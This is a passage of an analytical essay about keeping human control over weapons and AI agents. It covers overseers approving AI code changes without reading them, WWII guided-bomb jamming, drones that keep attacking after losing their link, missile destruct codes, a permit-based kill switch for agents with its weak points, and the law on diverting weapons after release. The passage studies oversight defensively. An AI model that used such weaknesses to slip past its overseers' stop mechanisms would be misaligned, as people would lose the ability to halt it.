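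Requiring approval for everything does not guarantee attention either. According to *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), Anthropic's data show that users approved 97 per cent of single requests; Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives a figure of 93 per cent, also attributed to Anthropic's data. These rates alone do not show that users were careless. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 and a careless user who approves everything will approve 100, so the approval rate is a poor way to tell them apart.

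Better evidence of overload comes from a setting where people have to read an AI's work before it is used. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it. To account for company-wide trends, they compared these changes with the output of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

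Output per developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers cautiously attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI, because part of the doubling occurred across all developers at once and could have had other causes. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

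The company did not hold the extra work until people could read it. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Because the total had tripled, people still commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. The amount of careful attention each person gave seems to have stayed roughly constant, much as the formula assumes, and the rest of the added pull requests were approved without comment or left to automated reviewers.

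Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence that thinner review need not quickly lead to disaster. But these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that works but is harder to maintain. The company was also an especially favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

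### What is easier for a software overseer

Unlike the bombardier, a software overseer doesn't work under fire. Keeping control of an agent takes time and money, but the overseer can take a break without putting a crew at risk. If designers make the agent wait for approval, the overseer can also handle one decision at a time, although a long queue creates pressure to hurry.

Software also keeps logs, so an overseer who missed an action can read about it later and correct it if it is reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions will take two irreversible ones on average, and reading the log afterwards can help only with the next attempt.

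The third advantage is that programs can do some of the checking. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a shift from personal inspection to evidence that the agent produces, including automated tests and screenshots, and mentions a coding tool that hands some approvals to a separate reviewer agent. No instrument on the launch aircraft could warn a bombardier that the bomb was drifting. Automated checks let one person supervise many more agents if they catch the errors that matter. A test can miss whatever its author did not think of, and an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

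Safety from enemy fire also makes it easier to give up control without noticing. A pilot who turned away from a falling Fritz-X knew he had ended the steering, but a reviewer who approves a change without reading it, and the company's managers, may still believe that people are checking the code. The company tracked merged pull requests, which showed the rise in output but not the decline in human review.

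## What happens when the control link is lost

Even a bombardier who never took his eyes off the flare could not steer the bomb if his commands did not reach it. The Allies had little chance of shooting down a falling Fritz-X, so they attacked the bombers and tried to break the radio link.

### How the Allies attacked the radio link

The first jammers were useless because they worked on the wrong frequencies. The Allies thought the control signals were around 20 MHz, less than half the true frequency. According to C.I.C. (1945), a US Navy magazine, this early jamming "seemed to improve morale without affecting the accuracy of the missiles". Naval Gazing adds that many sailors bought electric razors because of a rumour that the razors jammed the bombs.

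To find the control frequencies, the US Navy fitted two destroyer escorts with receivers covering a wide range of the radio spectrum and sent them to guard convoys that the Germans were likely to attack. On 6 November 1943, off Algeria, the ships picked up signals between 48 and 50 MHz just as lookouts saw aircraft launching guided weapons. By the next big attack, on 26 November, the crews had rebuilt their jammers for that band. One ship delayed jamming long enough to record a control signal, which laboratories at home used to design better equipment.

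Even on the right band, jamming was difficult. The bomb's antenna picked up signals from the bomber above better than signals from the ships below. The jammer also had to match both the bombardier's channel and one of the audio tones that carried his commands. C.I.C. reports that the weapons usually flew for under a minute and that the Navy trained operators to start jamming within 15 seconds of a signal appearing. If the signal appeared at release and jamming began 15 seconds later, a Fritz-X would have had about 18 seconds left to fall. By the two models given earlier, jamming would have prevented between 107 and 267 m of further correction. The bomb could still hit if the bombardier had already lined it up with the ship.

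*General Instructions for Guided Missile Countermeasure Systems* (Lutz, 1944), a US Naval Research Laboratory manual, distinguishes two kinds of jamming. *Blocking* drowns out the bombardier's commands and works only while the jammer stays on his frequency. *False control* imitates his commands to push the bomb off course. It requires accurate knowledge of the signal, but a short burst can be enough because the bombardier then needs time to bring the bomb back.

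The growing-push model shows why a late burst would be so damaging. Suppose a jammer pushes the bomb hard to one side between eight and five seconds before impact, moving the point of impact by about 47 m. If the bomb responds as slowly as AZON, the bombardier can then correct only about 27 m of that, so a bomb on course for the middle of a battleship lands 20 m away, just over the side. Blocking the control signal for the same three seconds would do little to protect the ship.

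The British found a way to jam the bomb's radio commands without knowing which of the 18 channels the bombardier was using. Like most radios of the time, the bomb's receiver converted every channel to one fixed frequency, about 3 MHz, before decoding it. The British Type 650 transmitted two powerful signals 3 MHz apart, which mixed inside the receiver and swamped the commands at that fixed frequency. Lutz advised against the method in March 1944 because the Americans were not sure of the fixed frequency and thought the two signals would be hard to coordinate. According to Naval Gazing, the British had the correct frequency.

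American engineers also built a jammer that could find the control signal, tune itself to it and steer the weapon into the sea. It reportedly did this to the Hs 293 by sending a series of right-turn commands, though it is unclear how many weapons it diverted. The receiver could not check who was sending a command, so anyone who could imitate the signal closely enough had the same control over the bomb as the bombardier while the override window was open.

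### Jamming and fighter cover

The hit rates make jamming look decisive. C.I.C. cites an estimate that nearly half the guided bombs launched around the time of the Salerno landings in September 1943 hit a ship or damaged one with a near miss. Off southern France in August 1944, where more than 60 ships carried jammers, about 20 bombs scored one hit. From spring 1944, the bombs hit no ship in any convoy guarded by the Navy's specially equipped jamming ships.

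But sailors could easily credit jamming with failures it had not caused. Lutz warned that so many Hs 293s were defective that it was "very easy to see a missile fall out of control" and assume a jammer had done it. Lutz could not adequately match the times when jamming began with the times when missiles seemed to go astray, and asked crews to record both.

Bollinger's comparison counts only Hs 293s that responded to their operators, which avoids some of this problem. These were about as likely to hit or do damage at Anzio in early 1944, where the Allies had jammers on the right band, as they had been at Salerno. After April 1944 they did significantly worse. This suggests that jamming worked, but only once the Allies had better equipment and more of it. The comparison may understate the effect, because a missile jammed from the start would look like one that never responded and be left out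 of the count.

Allied fighters reduced the number of bombs the Germans could launch. At Anzio, one bomber unit lost so many aircraft to fighters that the Luftwaffe withdrew it within days. The Allies also bombed an airfield used for the attacks, and about a week passed before guided bombs returned. Over Normandy, Naval Gazing reports, losses quickly forced the Germans to give up the campaign, and some units disbanded for lack of aircraft. Spitfires had also shot down the only German aircraft equipped to detect jamming, which may have delayed a German response.

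C.I.C. attributes the end of the attacks in August 1944 to a combination of causes, including jamming, and this seems right. Fighters were probably the more important cause, because they destroyed bombers and drove the survivors to attack in poor light. Jamming then reduced the chance that the remaining bombs would hit.

The Germans developed a wire-guided version of the Hs 293 that radio jamming could not affect. Reels on the aircraft and the missile unwound wire over up to 12 km. This version seems never to have reached combat, and it would not have protected the bomber from fighters.

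### Fibre-optic and self-guiding drones in Ukraine

Jamming has pushed drone makers in Ukraine in the same direction. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it using live video from its camera, usually over a radio link. Jamming can break this link, and so can hills or buildings as the drone descends towards its target.

A fibre-optic drone replaces the radio with a thin glass fibre that unwinds from a spool as the drone flies. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone, so there is no radio signal for the enemy to jam, and the pilot can steer the drone or turn it away until impact. But the drone has to carry the spool, can fly only as far as the fibre reaches, and loses the link if the fibre snags and breaks.

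*Terminal guidance* lets a drone finish an attack without the pilot. The pilot points the camera at a target and hands over control, and software on the drone keeps the target in view and steers towards it. Chivers (2025) described one such attack, on a building where Russian soldiers had a position, in the New York Times article *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone*. A Ukrainian operator flipped a switch to hand control to a drone called a Bumblebee. The drone lost its signal on the way down but kept adjusting its course and hit an outside wall. Drones flown by people had missed the same building. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

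The pilot can lose control far from the target. Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation told the defence publisher Janes that operators typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 m away, about the range at which Russian tactical jammers tend to work. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the range at which drones can recognise targets as an average of 1 km in combat and 2 km at best, up from 300 m. One manufacturer, TAF Drones, claims a shorter range for its own system, which locks on from up to 500 m, or 150 m for moving targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine to Mass-Produce Last Mile Smart Drone System That Locks Onto Targets*.

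At an assumed 20 m per second (72 km/h), a drone takes 25 to 50 seconds to cover 500 to 1,000 m. So if the link fails just after the pilot hands over control, nobody can intervene for about as long as a Fritz-X took to fall. But if the link survives, some systems still accept commands after locking on. At least one Ukrainian interceptor drone lets its pilot adjust the thrust or detonate the drone during the automatic approach.

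It is less clear how common terminal guidance is. The newsletter Trench Art dates its large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range strike drones. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes a developer for Ukraine's National Guard who said that both sides had the capability but that it was "not widely employed". The developer expected its use to grow over the following 18 months, so timing may explain part of the disagreement. A video feed that the Russians intercepted provides some evidence of its use. It shows a Ukrainian drone locking on to a target and continuing its attack after losing its signal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*.

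Longer-range drones can also lose their link well before the final approach. According to Trench Art (2026), Ukrainian special forces plan for this by using drones that compare the ground below with a stored map when they lose contact. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) cites a Ukrainian ministry's account of long-range drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach and use live video to identify military equipment. Recognising a type of equipment leaves more to the software than following a vehicle the pilot has already picked out.

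Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS, 2026) argues in a commentary that autonomous guidance makes drones immune to jamming because they no longer need a link. This is true of the final approach, but many of these drones still depend on an operator for earlier tasks, such as identifying a target (Institute for the Study of War, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*). Jamming can still stop an attack if it cuts the link before the pilot has chosen a target.

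A Fritz-X that lost its control link could only keep falling, whereas drones with terminal guidance keep attacking because their designers chose that behaviour. The designers had good reason, since an enemy could otherwise stop the drone by jamming its link. CSIS estimates that autonomous guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. But if the pilot realises after lock-on that the target is wrong, and the link is already gone, the pilot cannot call off the attack.

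### Whether to make nuclear missiles destructible after launch

The United States made a similar choice for its nuclear missiles. Crews can destroy test missiles by radio if they fly off course, but nobody can recall or destroy an operational missile after launch. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) argued for adding this ability, mainly to stop missiles launched by accident or without authorisation. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 to make every effort to render such a weapon harmless, yet the US government had deployed no way to do so in flight.

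Frankel's system would detect the launch, alert a command centre, let the authorities decide, and then send a coded destruct signal by satellite. The authorities would have far more time than a bombardier had. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, estimate that a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to Russia, and a submarine-launched one about half that. They propose several ways to neutralise the missile, including disarming its warhead. Frankel thought that silently disarming it would not be enough, because the target country might see the missile coming and retaliate. The launching country would have to warn the other side and destroy the missile visibly, perhaps by setting off the warhead high in space at very low power so that satellites could confirm the explosion.

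The main objection is that an enemy might learn to send the destruct signal. The US Air Force's Strategic Air Command refused to put destruct mechanisms on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in flight. Even if the Soviets never found a way, the missiles would be less useful as a deterrent if American leaders came to doubt that they would arrive, or if the enemy came to believe they would not. Frankel also found retired submarine commanders uneasy about the extra complexity, although they preferred a destruct system to electronic locks that would stop them from launching.

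Frankel first replies that the code would be hard to guess. A code of 32 ones and zeros has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If the missile accepts only *n* attempts, the chance of guessing correctly is *n* ÷ 2³², or about one in 43 million for 100 attempts. Because each code is random, discovering an old one doesn't help an enemy guess the next. The military could change the codes regularly and send the new ones encrypted with a random key.

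A spy could still steal a current code. Frankel proposed splitting codes between storage sites so that no single theft would expose much of the arsenal, but he accepted that the risk could not be eliminated. The final protection would be a second, "disable" code. Once leaders had irrevocably decided on war, they could send it to make a missile permanently ignore the destruct code.

This answers much of the objection, but after sending the disable code, leaders could no longer stop a launch they had ordered by mistake. Frankel would therefore delay sending it if they had launched because of a warning of attack, which would give them about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was true. If it was, the enemy could still use a stolen destruct code during those minutes. So the proposal is most convincing for a single unauthorised launch in peacetime, and least convincing for a large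 launch on warning, where leaders would most want both the chance to destroy their own missiles and certainty that the enemy could not destroy them with the code. Frankel also acknowledged that leaders might launch more readily if they thought they could reverse the decision, but considered this unrealistic.

The idea of destroying or disarming a missile after launch has come up several times. Cole (2001) reported that former senator Sam Nunn proposed self-destruct devices as a cheaper and more effective protection against accidental launches than missile defence. Allen and Levin argue that radio links are now much easier to secure, and want the US missile modernisation programme to include the ability to disarm a launched warhead. When they wrote, the United States still had no such system.

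### Software that stops without permission

A missile built to Frankel's design would continue unless it received an order to stop, but software can be designed to stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down.

For an AI agent, a supervising program might send a permit every ten seconds, each valid for a little over 30 seconds. A separate program carries out each of the agent's actions only if it first finds a current permit. This check should sit outside the agent so that stopping does not depend on the agent's cooperation. If the overseer withdraws permission, the supervising program crashes or somebody cuts the connection, the last permit expires and the actions stop.

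The overseer no longer needs a working link to stop the agent, but may have to wait for the permit to expire. In the time budget, the permit's remaining life replaces the sending time *s*. With a 30-second permit, an agent could still delete many files after the overseer decides to stop it. A shorter permit reduces this delay but makes accidental stops more likely. Suppose a new permit is sent every 10 seconds and one in 100 is lost at random. If a single loss stops the agent, it will stop about 86 times a day. If it takes three losses in a row, it will stop about once every four months on average. Real network faults tend to come in clusters, so three losses in a row would happen more often than this.

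An attacker who jams the permits can stop the agent, but would have to forge permits to keep it running. The supervising program can make forgery difficult by signing each permit with a secret key and giving it a new number, so that an attacker cannot record an old one and send it again. The Fritz-X's receiver had no comparable check.

Permits protect better against a lost link than against an inattentive overseer. If the supervising program renews them automatically, a valid permit shows only that the program is running, and the agent can continue unwatched for hours. Requiring a person to approve each renewal would solve this, but someone asked every ten seconds would soon approve by reflex. A sensible compromise might be to renew permits automatically for a limited period, such as an hour, and then require a person to look at the agent's work.

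Stopping can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that switches off its controls on a motorway may cause a crash, and a drone that cuts its motors may fall on someone. An agent that stops halfway through moving records between databases may leave some in both places and others in neither. If many agents depend on the same supervising program, a failure in that program can stop them all at once, perhaps during work that people rely on.

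Designers have to decide in advance what stopping means at each stage of a task. A car might pull over, a drone might land, and an agent might finish or reverse its current transfer, then accept no more work. These fallback actions take time and can fail, so they need their own limits. They also need to work without the control link, since losing it triggers them.

Whether an agent should stop or continue depends on the harm each would do and on why the link is likely to fail. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of being in the middle of a harmful mistake when contact is lost. Stopping it then does less expected harm if letting the mistake continue would be more than 99 times as harmful as interrupting good work. An agent tidying a company's files could easily meet that test, since an interruption might waste a few minutes and a bad deletion might take weeks to repair. A program controlling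 a patient's ventilator would not meet it, because interrupting the program could kill the patient. It should keep the patient breathing on its last safe settings and sound an alarm.

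## Calling off a weapon after release

A bombardier could usually start steering later if he wanted his Fritz-X to miss than if he wanted it to hit. Suppose the bomb is falling towards the centre line of a battleship 32 m wide when the bombardier realises that the ship is friendly. He needs to move the point of impact only 16 m sideways to miss. This takes about 7 seconds of full steering by the steady-push formula given earlier, or about 3 seconds by the growing-push version. Correcting a 350 m error takes the whole fall.

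The table shows how long before impact the bomb has to start changing course for each purpose. The times leave out the bombardier's delay and the bomb's lag, which was about a second if it resembled AZON's.

| Purpose | Distance | Steady push | Growing push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a centred bomb to the ship's side | 16 m | 7 s | 3 s |
| Move a centred bomb 30 m clear of the side | 46 m | 12 s | 6 s |
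| Bring back a bomb that is 100 m off | 100 m | 18 s | 9 s |
| Bring back a bomb that is 350 m off | 350 m | 33.5 s | 33.5 s |

With eight seconds left before impact, the bombardier could still steer a well-aimed bomb into the water beside the ship, but it was too late to bring a bomb that was 100 m off back onto the target.

The second row adds 30 m of clearance because a bomb that narrowly misses the ship can still do harm, as when a near miss jammed *Italia*'s rudder. The 30 m figure is invented, but any such margin makes the abort deadline earlier. If the bomb had to land 84 m clear of the ship's side, aborting would take as long as correcting a 100 m error.

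Aborting also takes less skill than correcting the bomb's aim. The bombardier can hold the stick hard over until impact, in any direction except along the length of the ship. To correct the aim, he must judge how hard to push and when to stop so that the bomb ends at the target. But an aiming error is visible from the start of the fall, while the reason to abort may arise at any moment, including when it is too late to steer the bomb away.

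The bombardier also had an advantage in that a ship at sea usually has empty water around it. A crew calling off a strike on a land target has to find somewhere else for the weapon to explode.

### Diverting a laser-guided weapon

Air crews today call the deliberate diversion of a guided weapon in flight a *shift cold*. *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic and International Humanitarian Law*, by Michael Schmitt and Lieutenant Colonel Matthew King in Just Security, gives the example of a pilot who checks that an enemy leader is alone in an isolated place and releases a weapon. A drone's video then shows civilians walking into the area, so the pilot guides the weapon to a spot where it should hurt nobody. The United States and its partners have used the tactic in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and the Israeli Air Force uses it too. The American military classes it as a *post-launch abort*, a deliberate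 act that makes a precision weapon miss its target.

Diverting a weapon after release works mainly with laser-guided weapons. A device called a designator shines coded pulses of laser light on the target, and a seeker in the weapon's nose detects reflected light with the same code and guides the weapon towards it. The designator can be on the launching aircraft, on another aircraft or with troops on the ground. To divert the weapon, the person controlling the designator moves the spot of light and the weapon follows it.

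Switching the laser off is not a safe substitute for moving the spot. *Close Air Support* (2014), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for air attacks near friendly troops, warns that a weapon whose seeker loses the spot becomes unpredictable. The spot therefore has to stay within the seeker's field of view while it moves. If the safe place is 300 m to one side, it lies about 6 degrees off the weapon's path from 3 km away, but about 17 degrees off from 1 km. The surface also matters. Water reflects laser light in only one direction, so a lake might be a poor place for the spot even if it is a good place for the explosion.

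A crew usually cannot call off a weapon that flies to coordinates by satellite navigation, because they enter the coordinates before release. Some newer weapons also have a laser seeker, and a crew can use the laser to redirect them in flight.

Schmitt and King give flight times from under 30 seconds to over a minute, depending on the weapon and the height and distance of release. A longer flight gives people more time to wander into the target area, but it also gives the crew more time to react. The time needed to divert the weapon depends on how quickly it can turn and how far it has to move. A missile is generally more agile than a bomb, and it may not have to move as far because its warhead is usually smaller. The warhead of a Hellfire, the missile that American drones commonly carry, often weighs under 20 lb (9 kg), while laser-guided bombs typically weigh between 500 and 2,000 lb (about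 230 to 900 kg).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a missile can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared and must land 50 m away to spare a passer-by. Moving that far takes about 2 seconds. A large bomb that can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared and must land 400 m away needs about 13 seconds. If the crew takes 6 seconds to notice the passer-by, decide and start moving the spot, they can spare anyone who appears more than about 8 seconds before the missile lands, or more than about 19 seconds before the bomb does.

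In this example, doubling the flight from 30 to 60 seconds doubles the number of people likely to arrive after release. All of them arrive too late if nobody can divert the weapon. If the crew can divert it, only people who arrive in the last 8 or 19 seconds are too late, and a longer flight doesn't change their number. Being able to divert a weapon is therefore most useful on long flights, provided that the crew notices each newcomer and has somewhere safe to send the weapon.

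Both conditions are hard to meet. According to Schmitt and King, the crew needs live video sharp enough to show civilians, with no cloud in the way and enough bandwidth to carry it. Someone with the authority to decide must also know how valuable the target is and who might be near the new point of impact. The choice is easy when a minor target stands in the middle of a desert, but much harder when the target is important, the risk to civilians is small, and there is no time for discussion.

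### Why US doctrine calls it a last resort

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are wary of post-launch abort. Weapons in close air support typically fly for less than 30 seconds, so the crew would have to decide very early to shift the point of impact significantly. The chiefs call the procedure one "of last resort", urge caution in towns and warn that moving the point of impact may itself put civilians or friendly troops at greater risk. They also tell staff not to present it to decision-makers as a way to reduce harm to civilians. This advice is sensible if commanders would approve riskier strikes because they expect to be able to divert the weapon. Frankel acknowledged the same possibility for nuclear missiles.

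An "abort" call normally comes before release, when stopping an attack is simple. A controller on the ground or in another aircraft repeats the word over the radio, and the pilot doesn't drop the weapon. The chiefs want everyone on the channel to feel free to make this call whenever they think it necessary.

After release, the crew may divert the weapon only if the ground commander has authorised this beforehand. The controller must also have approved an alternative point of impact, or at least a direction and distance from the target, and the crew must know in which circumstances to use it. If nobody has mentioned diverting the weapon, the crew may not treat that as permission to do so.

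This procedure moves most of the deciding, *d* in the time budget, to before the release, so the crew no longer has to search for a safe place or ask for permission while the weapon is falling. But the plan can be out of date by the time they need it, because civilians may have walked into the alternative point of impact. Schmitt and King add that planners often lack the time and intelligence to choose such a point when they are attacking a target that has only just appeared.

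The chiefs compare what different aircraft can see and do, and rate the communications delay as significant only for unmanned aircraft. A drone's operator sees the newcomer late, and the command to move the spot also arrives late.

### A diversion near Shaddadi

On 9 September 2015, an unmanned coalition aircraft attacked an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi, Syria. According to a US Defense Department account quoted in the BBC's *How "shift cold" works*, a motorcycle approached the checkpoint after the aircraft had released its weapon. The crew picked out an empty field nearby and sent the weapon there instead.

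Before the release, the crew knew about a checkpoint but knew of no passing traffic that worried them. The new information was that a vehicle was moving on the approach, and few changes would be easier to notice on video. The Defense Department's wording suggests that the crew chose a nearby field during the flight, without the prior arrangement that the Joint Chiefs require for close air support, although this strike may not have fallen under those rules.

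The account gives neither the flight time nor the moment when the motorcycle appeared, so readers cannot tell how much time the crew had to spare. The military also chose to publicise this case, which was a success. It proves that a crew can notice, decide and divert within a single flight, but not how often crews try this and fail.

### The checkpoint at Al Hatra

Six months earlier, on 13 March 2015, coalition aircraft had attacked another Islamic State checkpoint, near Al Hatra in Iraq. U.S. Central Command's *Executive Summary of Allegations of Civilian Casualties* (2015) reports that two vehicles arrived and parked inside the target area before the strike. Their drivers got out and dealt with the men at the checkpoint for about 40 minutes, while other vehicles stopped briefly and drove on. The aircrew reported this to the operations centre. Both concluded that the drivers belonged to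 the Islamic State, so the crew and the centre's strike cell went ahead with the attack.

Four more people got out of the two vehicles after the crew had released the weapons, just before impact. Investigators found them on the aircraft's video and concluded that the crew had no opportunity to detect them before the weapons hit. The investigating officer judged that all four were probably civilians, partly because the military presumes that unidentified people are civilians. One may have been a child, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command completes Iraq civilian casualty investigation* (2015). An Iraqi woman whose car the strike destroyed had reported five dead passengers.

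Going by the official account, no one could have called this strike off in time. The four people were presumably in the parked cars throughout, out of the cameras' view, and became visible only when the override window had closed or was about to. A faster operator would have gained a second or two at most. The crew and the operations centre had a better opportunity in the 40 minutes beforehand, when they could still have considered who else was in the cars. They spent that time watching the drivers, whose long stay they took as a sign of guilt.

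The investigators found that the strike was lawful and that the weapons had worked properly. Outsiders can check little of this, because the military blacked out more than half of the pages it released.

### The warning in Kabul

The American strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 went wrong much earlier. Three days before, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 Afghan civilians at the airport, where US forces were running an evacuation. According to Roll Call (2021), several intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla loaded with explosives. The military followed a white Corolla for eight hours. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid group and had no connection with the Islamic State.

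A strike cell in Qatar tracked the car, and General Chris Donahue, the ground force commander at the airport, approved the launch, according to Janes. The crew fired one Hellfire and set it to explode inside the parked car to limit damage nearby. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians* reports that operators had spent up to four or five minutes watching the courtyard where the car stopped. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, later reviewed the footage and found a child visible about two minutes before the launch. He told reporters that the strike cell "100% did not pick up on the child" at the time, according to CBS News.

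Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the CIA sent an urgent warning just after the launch that civilians were likely in the area, possibly including children in the car. The warning came too late, and the missile hit seconds later. This account rests on three unnamed sources, and the CIA declined to comment. It is unclear whether the military had told the intelligence agencies that it was about to fire. If it had not, the CIA's analysts could not have known how urgent their warning was.

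The warning came too late because of *s* in the time budget, the time to send a command. The analysts had noticed the problem and made a decision, but their message had to pass from one institution to another before anyone could move the laser spot. Even an earlier warning might have failed, because the car was in a residential compound in a crowded city and the crew would have needed a safe place to send the missile within a few hundred metres.

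Two minutes before the launch, by contrast, the crew could have spared the child by not firing. But people who have spent eight hours becoming convinced that a car is a bomb are poorly prepared to notice a child beside it. Said's investigation interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved (U.S. Department of Defense, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, 2021). It found confirmation bias and communication breakdowns but no violation of the law of war (KTVZ, *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*).

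### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack, even one that has already begun, if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection. They must also do so if they can expect the attack to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

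The article doesn't distinguish between a bomb on the aircraft and a bomb in the air, so Schmitt and King think it covers shift cold. They find it hard to see how there could be no duty to divert a weapon if the person controlling it concludes that the civilian harm will be excessive and knows of a place where it would do much less harm. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* gives redirecting a munition in flight as an example of how crews have dealt with unexpected risks to civilians.

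The duty is narrow. It applies only to people who can still act, so it has no force once a satellite-guided bomb is on its way. It also depends on what has "become apparent", and nothing became apparent to the crew at Al Hatra until it was too late. The duty doesn't forbid all civilian harm, but crews sometimes divert a weapon because their own commanders have set a stricter limit on casualties than the law does.

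This duty is in some tension with the Joint Chiefs' insistence on prior approval. If a crew sees a school bus pull up and nobody has authorised a post-launch abort, theManual on close air support does not allow them to divert the weapon. According to Schmitt and King's article, however, subordinates generally have the authority to cancel an attack where the law of war requires it, especially if the commander cannot see the new risk. The legal duty ought to prevail, but a crew with 15 seconds left should not have to work that out.

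### Whether a diversion is a new attack

The law is harder to apply when there are also civilians at the second point of impact. Schmitt and King argue that a diversion continues the original attack, because the aircraft, the weapon and the people controlling it are the same, and they are guiding the weapon away from a point. If a diversion counted as a new attack, they say, a crew that steered a missile away from a crowd and towards two bystanders would be committing the war crime of attacking civilians, and the law would require the crew to let more people die.

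The legal scholar Adil Haque agrees that such a diversion should be lawful but rejects the reasoning. In Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic*, he points out that the law forbids directing an attack at any civilian object, which on its face includes an empty car park. The proportionality rule is just as much of a problem, because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage. Sending a missile into a field brings no military advantage, so even slight harm to civilians there would seem excessive.

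Haque then shows that calling a diversion a continuation of the original attack doesn't solve the problem. In one case, an operator launches a missile at a proper military target and, while it is in the air, learns that a beloved cultural leader is within range. The operator redirects the missile at the leader to demoralise the population. This is plainly illegal, even though the aircraft, weapon and crew are the same. In a second case, the operator illegally redirects the missile to a more valuable military target that has far too many civilians around it. The usual rules apply whether the redirection is a new attack or part of the old one.

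Haque prefers to treat a humanitarian diversion as the end of the attack. The law defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary", and a crew that sends a missile into a field to spare civilians is not trying to harm the adversary. He compares the crew to a pilot who, after his jet is crippled on the way to a target, steers it to the least populated place to crash. Even if the crash destroys a house, the pilot has not attacked it. But a crew that redirects a missile at another military target, or at civilians in order to hurt the enemy, has begun a new attack.

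Haque acknowledges difficulties with this account. If only violence against the adversary counts as an attack, then an operator who killed civilians out of cruelty would not be attacking them, and the law would have to prohibit the killing in some other way. Another difficulty arises if the crew diverts the missile because its own soldiers have walked into the target area, and the only alternative is a street with civilians in it. If the attack is over, the rule on proportionality would seem not to apply, and the crew could send the missile towards any number of civilians to save a few soldiers. Haque answers that the rule also governs how an attack ends.

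Schmitt and King reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. They would treat the soldiers' survival as the new military advantage and weigh it against the expected harm to civilians in the street. They add that this involves more than comparing numbers, because armed forces have always placed a very high value on protecting their own troops. They admit that this leaves commanders a great deal of discretion.

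Haque's argument about continuity is the more convincing one. Schmitt and King could reply that they meant only diversions that avoid harm, not the two cases he invents. But then the diversion is lawful because of its purpose, and it is irrelevant that the aircraft and crew are the same. Their practical objection still holds, because it would be perverse to read the law as punishing a crew for killing fewer civilians. Haque himself accepts that the rules may really conflict, in which case lawyers would have to decide which duty takes priority.

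Haque also raises a moral point that applies to any abort. A crew that diverts a weapon to spare civilians may attack the same target later and harm others. The combined harm from the diverted weapon and the later attack could outweigh what the attackers gain. Haque does not think this makes diversion wrong in general, but it means that the consequences of an abort can include harm from a later attack.

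### Weapons that can break off and try again

Calling off an attack is much less wasteful with a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then crashes into it. The operator of one well-known model, the Israeli Harop, chooses a target from the video and sends the aircraft into a dive. If something changes, the operator can call off the dive and attack again later with the same aircraft. Atherton writes in *Watch This Drone Turn Into A Missile* that it can keep circling for up to six hours after an aborted dive.

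An operator who breaks off a Harop's attack can start another, with a new period before impact in which to decide. A Fritz-X bombardier had to settle every doubt during the bomb's single fall, and a crew that diverts a missile away from its target, known as shifting cold, loses the missile. The Harop's operator can break off just to take another look, so it should be easier to act on a vague suspicion.

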